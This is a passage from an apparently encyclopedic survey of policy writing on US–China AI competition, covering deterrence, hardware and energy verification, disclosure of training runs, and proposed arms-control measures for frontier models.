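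In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more than the facts. A belief that a rival was close to an unstoppable weapon could start a war even if the weapon was impossible. But he doubts that China would necessarily want to attack American AI projects. Its leaders might prefer to let the United States develop the technology first, then copy it and use it more effectively. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that officials in neither country seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. In this they differed from officials in Berlin in 1914.

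### Commercial growth or a bid for dominance

Separating commercial projects from military ones could reduce the danger, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for RAND and Perry World House, explain that ordinary arms control would struggle to do this. Civilian and military AI are often the same thing in practice, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable. Its members could require separate hardware, particular safety procedures or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from profitable markets.

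This could work for a system that picks targets or controls drones. It is less useful against the danger Hendrycks and Khoja worry about, because they believe most leading AI companies are planning for automated research. A company could sell its products openly, have no military customers, and still start a recursion. A foreign government would learn little about the risk from the commercial label.

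Rivals would learn most from acts that a state seeking dominance would be reluctant to take. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends one such act, though for a different reason. It proposes putting data centres in remote areas, where a rival could attack them without killing civilians. A government that left its best computers exposed like this would give up some of its chance to win by surprise. It would also expose a very expensive industry to attack by any other enemy, which is why the RAND analysts advise the reverse.

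Publishing models is another possible sign of restraint, since a country that gives its AI away has less of a monopoly. However, a developer could publish one model and keep a better one. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, but sees them as a base for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

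### Disclosure and its risks

Kreps makes the strongest case for disclosure. She thinks governments could track each other's AI projects without seeing complete designs or training data if developers published test results and how much computing they use. She also suggests auditing hardware and measuring energy use, which would not require intrusive inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose verifying where chips are and, later, using AI to help inspect data centres.

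Checking the location of chips would show whether someone had moved them to an undeclared site. Energy use would show that a data centre was working hard, and perhaps something about the pattern of the work. Only an on-site inspection or access to the system itself could come close to showing whether AI was doing research unsupervised. A government could also announce a very large training run in advance and give its purpose and approximate length. Such a notice, like a Russian announcement of the Period Preparatory to War, would calm a rival only if the rival could check it.

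Kreps herself admits that a state that discloses its work may fall behind one that does not, and she thinks China, for example, might see an advantage in secrecy. Arnold adds that information detailed enough to let a state judge a rival's progress may also let it copy the rival's work. A country could also alarm its rivals by truthfully reporting that its AI was close to running its own research, since that would confirm what they feared. If it also gave the location and dates, it would help them plan an attack.

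Kreps also concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than a long, uncertain approach, but she assumes that governments can already see test results and the scale of training. Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that fast competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. If it also makes them more secretive, a fast approach will lack the transparency that Kreps assumes.

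The tools for checking are also immature. Arnold objected in August 2025 that the proposal depended on AI-assisted verification that did not yet exist. A month later, Hendrycks and Khoja called work on such verification early but promising. They do not expect governments to hurry, and they argue that only the threat of sabotage will give governments a strong enough reason to accept inspections.

Schmidt returned to the subject in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, with the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford. According to the summary in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese version of the article, they think arms control could ease the rivalry between the United States and China. It would restrict models that are too capable in fields such as cyberattack and biological design, and set conditions for their release. Such rules have the advantage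 that other countries can test a model once it is public. An unreleased model is much harder to check, and the three acknowledge that monitoring would be difficult.
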